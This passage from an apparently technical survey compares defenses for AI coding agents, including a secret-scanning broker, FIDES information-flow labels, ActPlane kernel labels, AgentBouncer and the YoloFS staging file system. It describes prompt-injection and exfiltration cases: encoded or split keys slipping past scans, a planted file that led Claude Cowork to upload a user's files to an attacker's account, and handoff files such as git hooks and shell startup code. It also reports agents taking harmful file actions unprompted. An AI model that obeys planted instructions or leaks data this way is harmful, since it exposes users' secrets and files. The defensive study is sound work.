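Both attacks that succeeded against the full version of ZTAC were leaks of this kind. In them, the agent encoded or split an access key. The broker scans outgoing requests for text that looks like a secret, and the scan stopped two other attacks that put an unaltered key in the web address or a header, but it can't recognize every encoding. Commey included the two successful attacks to show where the system's guarantee ends.

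A leak from Claude Cowork, which an outside party reported to Anthropic, had a similar cause. Cowork's virtual machine could contact only approved domains, including Anthropic's own, which the product needs to work. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and an access key for the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the folder to that account. The network proxy allowed the upload because Anthropic's domain was approved.

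Anthropic had thought of the list of approved domains as a filter on destinations. It now suggests treating each entry as a "capability grant", because approving a domain allows the use of every function there. Its fix is a second proxy that passes requests to Anthropic's servers only if they carry the session's own token. This proxy runs inside the virtual machine because the servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from those of other programs.

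This incident happened partly because a name was confused with an object. The domain was correct, but the key belonged to the wrong account. The new proxy checks something closer to the account. This check doesn't help if the agent sends a secret to a permitted account that other people can read, such as a public bug tracker.

Commey suggests that no single agent should have both sensitive data and a way to send it out. This is difficult to apply strictly, because an agent that uses a remote model sends everything it reads to the model's provider. ZTAC's rules identify an address only by host and port, so they couldn't distinguish two accounts at the same provider. Commey recommends that the broker attach the model's key. This would also prevent a leak like Cowork's if the broker rejected every other key.

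### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control attaches a label to data and updates it as the data moves. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, present FIDES, a system from Microsoft that does this for an agent's tool calls. Each label records who may read the data and whether its source is trusted. When the agent combines data x and y,

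readers(x, y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y),

and the result is trusted only if both x and y are. FIDES can't determine which parts of a conversation influenced the model's answer, so the answer gets the combined label of everything the model has read.

Before a tool call, FIDES can apply two rules. An action with consequences may go ahead only if the model chose it on the basis of trusted data. Data may go to a set of recipients R only if

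R ⊆ readers(data).

Suppose Dana's agent reads `.env`, which only Dana may see, and a stranger's bug report, which is untrusted. Everything the model writes afterwards is labeled private and untrusted, so the agent can't post a reply or make an important change. Researchers call this spread of restrictions "label explosion".

FIDES reduces the problem by hiding data from the model. If a tool returns something with a more restrictive label than the conversation so far, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading it. If the next step depends on the content, the model can query a second model that has no tools, as in CaMeL. FIDES can limit the answer to yes or no, which makes it hard for the answer to carry a planted instruction.

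Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Their basic agent puts every tool result into the conversation. The last four columns show the percentage of tasks each agent completed when nobody attacked it.

| Agent | Successful attacks | Office | Travel | Banking | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no rules | 152 | 75 | 70 | 99 | 93 |
| Basic, with rules | 0 | 37 | 73 | 38 | 20 |
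| FIDES, no rules | 21 | 64 | 50 | 65 | 64 |
| FIDES, with rules | 0 | 59 | 41 | 53 | 48 |

The zeros were close to guaranteed, because the researchers labeled a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it and excluded cases they thought the benchmark had misjudged. The task results are more informative. With the rules on, hiding data raised the average completion rate by about 8 percentage points, and by 16 with the stronger model o1.

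Many of the failed banking tasks asked the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. Reading the file made the conversation untrusted, so the rules blocked the payment. FIDES would probably also block a coding agent that acts on a bug report, as SEAgent's main rule would, but the researchers didn't test FIDES on coding.

FIDES also tracks only direct flows of data, so an attacker who can observe which tools the agent calls may learn something about a secret that influenced those calls. Costa and colleagues rejected a stronger guarantee because it would forbid almost every visible action after the agent had read something private.

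Like SEAgent, FIDES treats a shell command as a single tool call. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead moves the labels into the Linux kernel. When a process reads a labeled file, it takes on the label and passes it to its child processes and to the files it writes. A rule can then keep `.env` data from reaching the network, however many programs handle it. If a program copied `.env` to `backup.txt` while ActPlane was running, the copy should carry the label too. None of the file checks described so far could do that in general.

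ActPlane slowed agent tasks by 1.9% and a build of the Linux kernel by up to 8.4%. On a benchmark that Zheng and colleagues built from the instruction files of 64 projects, it resolved 2.0 to 3.2 times as many rule violations as the alternatives, which included labels at the level of tool calls.

These labels can spread too far as well. If Dana's test runner reads `.env`, its log files get the label, and so does any command that reads those logs. Roy considers ActPlane the closest match to the compiler rule, but finds that it breaks the build because the compiler inherits the agent's label when the agent starts it, and the kernel then denies it access to the protected files. An exception for the compiler fixes the build, but also lets the agent get at those files by running the compiler.

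### Files that another tool later runs

A handoff file is a file the agent writes that a tool outside the sandbox later runs or acts on. Examples include a code editor's task settings, a git hook and a build script. The agent has permission to write in the project, and the check identifies the new file correctly. The harm comes later, when a tool with Dana's full authority uses the file.

To stop handoffs, the rules have to cover every file that some tool outside the sandbox will run or obey. That set depends on the tools Dana has installed, and it grows when she adds an editor extension. Resolving a path doesn't show which programs will read the file later, so the rule writer has to know which files each tool runs or obeys. The result is another deny list, which fails if it omits even one of those files.

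Commey made this list harder to evade. Some tools recognize a special folder by a particular file inside it, whatever the folder is called. ZTAC's rules name that file, so they still apply if the folder has a different name. A tool that looks for some other file isn't covered until someone adds a rule for it.

Of the eight handoff attacks in Commey's test, ZTAC held five for review and blocked the other three, which came from scripts. ZTAC has no rule against editing tests or build files, because such edits are much of a coding agent's work. Commey says the only way to determine whether one is safe is to review the change.

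The tool that reads the file can also provide some protection. After reports that Claude Code had run a project's hooks before the user trusted the folder, Anthropic advised developers to treat opening a project like a request from the internet. If every editor and build tool did this, H would be smaller. Anthropic also warns that an instruction planted in a memory or instruction file can influence the agent's later sessions, so the program that acts on a handoff file may be the agent itself.

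### Judging each request against the task

AgentBouncer, Joos and Pradel's system for pausing system calls, tries to judge purpose directly. Its language model assesses whether the user's task needs a request and whether the request is safe. The model refuses an unsafe request even if the task needs it. The less clear the need, the more certain the request's safety must be for the model to allow it.

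A rule about the file alone can't always decide whether to allow a write, because the right answer can depend on what the user asked for. For example, the system should let an agent add a line to the shell's startup file if the user asked to change the folders where the shell looks for programs, but not if the user asked for an update to a README.

The deciding model receives the task, the tool call, the agent's stated reason and the request, but not the output of earlier tools, because that might contain planted instructions. An average task produced 28,167 requests. A fixed list of 60 allow rules settled almost 97% of them and earlier decisions settled most of the rest, so only about eight requests per task reached the model. This added 47 seconds and about a third of a cent to each task, and only 0.25% of harmless tool calls failed because of a refusal.

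Most of the attacks that still succeeded consisted of steps that look harmless on their own, such as reading a file that might be sensitive. Attacks succeeded about twice as often when the attacker could add text to the task description, which the deciding model reads.

Handoff files are a weak point. Five of 20 attempts to plant code in the shell's startup file succeeded, because the deciding model is given a program's request to write the file but not the content to be written. Joos and Pradel suggest showing it the content. They add that a step may not look unsafe if it takes effect only after the agent has finished, as with code that an automated build runs later.

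AgentBouncer wouldn't enforce Roy's rule either. It lets the agent read secrets and is designed only to keep them from untrusted servers. It also saves each decision by operation, file and type of access, but not by program. If it allowed the compiler to read a protected file, it would also allow any other program to read that file during the same task.

### Holding changes until someone has reviewed them

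YoloFS, a Linux file system for agents, delays the effects of a command instead of predicting them. Zhong, Liao and colleagues designed it after studying 290 public reports of agents misusing files (*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 2026). In the reports of actual harm or a demonstrated attack, 44% of the harmful operations were writes, 39% were deletions and 17% were leaks. Planted instructions played a part in only 21 of the 290 reports, while the model chose a wrong action in 130. People are more likely to report dramatic losses than small ones, so these shares may not reflect ordinary use, but they do suggest that being able to undo changes would prevent a lot of damage.

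YoloFS gives the agent a view of the disk where its changes appear to take effect, but stores them separately and leaves the real files unchanged until the user commits them. After each command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and shows the agent which files the command created, changed or deleted. The agent can return to an earlier snapshot, but it can't commit its own work.

Because YoloFS holds back every write, it doesn't need a list of handoff files. Dana would have a chance to reject a new one before her editor or any other tool outside YoloFS ran it, but she would still have to notice the dangerous change among all the others.

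Zhong and colleagues tested YoloFS on 11 small tasks in which a routine command also damaged files. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten tasks and asked the user first in one. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight tasks without being told to look for it. In the other three, it took the changes for normal effects of the command. In one of these, an installation script had replaced the project's `.env` with default values. With YoloFS, the real files were still intact in all 11 tasks, and the user could have rejected the changes.

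The file system also reduced interruptions. On 112 routine file tasks, Claude Code averaged 0.4 prompts per task with YoloFS and 0.9 without it, and its success rates were 99% and 98%. Codex, using its own sandbox, also averaged 0.4 prompts. In a test based on Linux kernel development, YoloFS was as fast as an ordinary file system, except that it took 3.5 seconds longer to commit more than 100,000 files.

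Nobody can undo a read, so YoloFS has to decide whether to allow it before it happens. Dana can set a path to "allow", "deny" or "ask", and a rule for one file overrides the rule for its folder. If she sets `.env` to "ask", the prompt names the program that is trying to read the file, so she could let the test runner read it once and refuse a search tool. But a rule she saves from the prompt applies to every program. Rules also apply to paths, so a rule for `.env` presumably wouldn't cover the hard link `CHANGELOG.txt`.

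YoloFS can't take back a message that a program has already sent over the network. In the tests, a script answered the prompts and no person reviewed the staged changes, so the results don't show how many users would have noticed the replaced `.env` before committing it.
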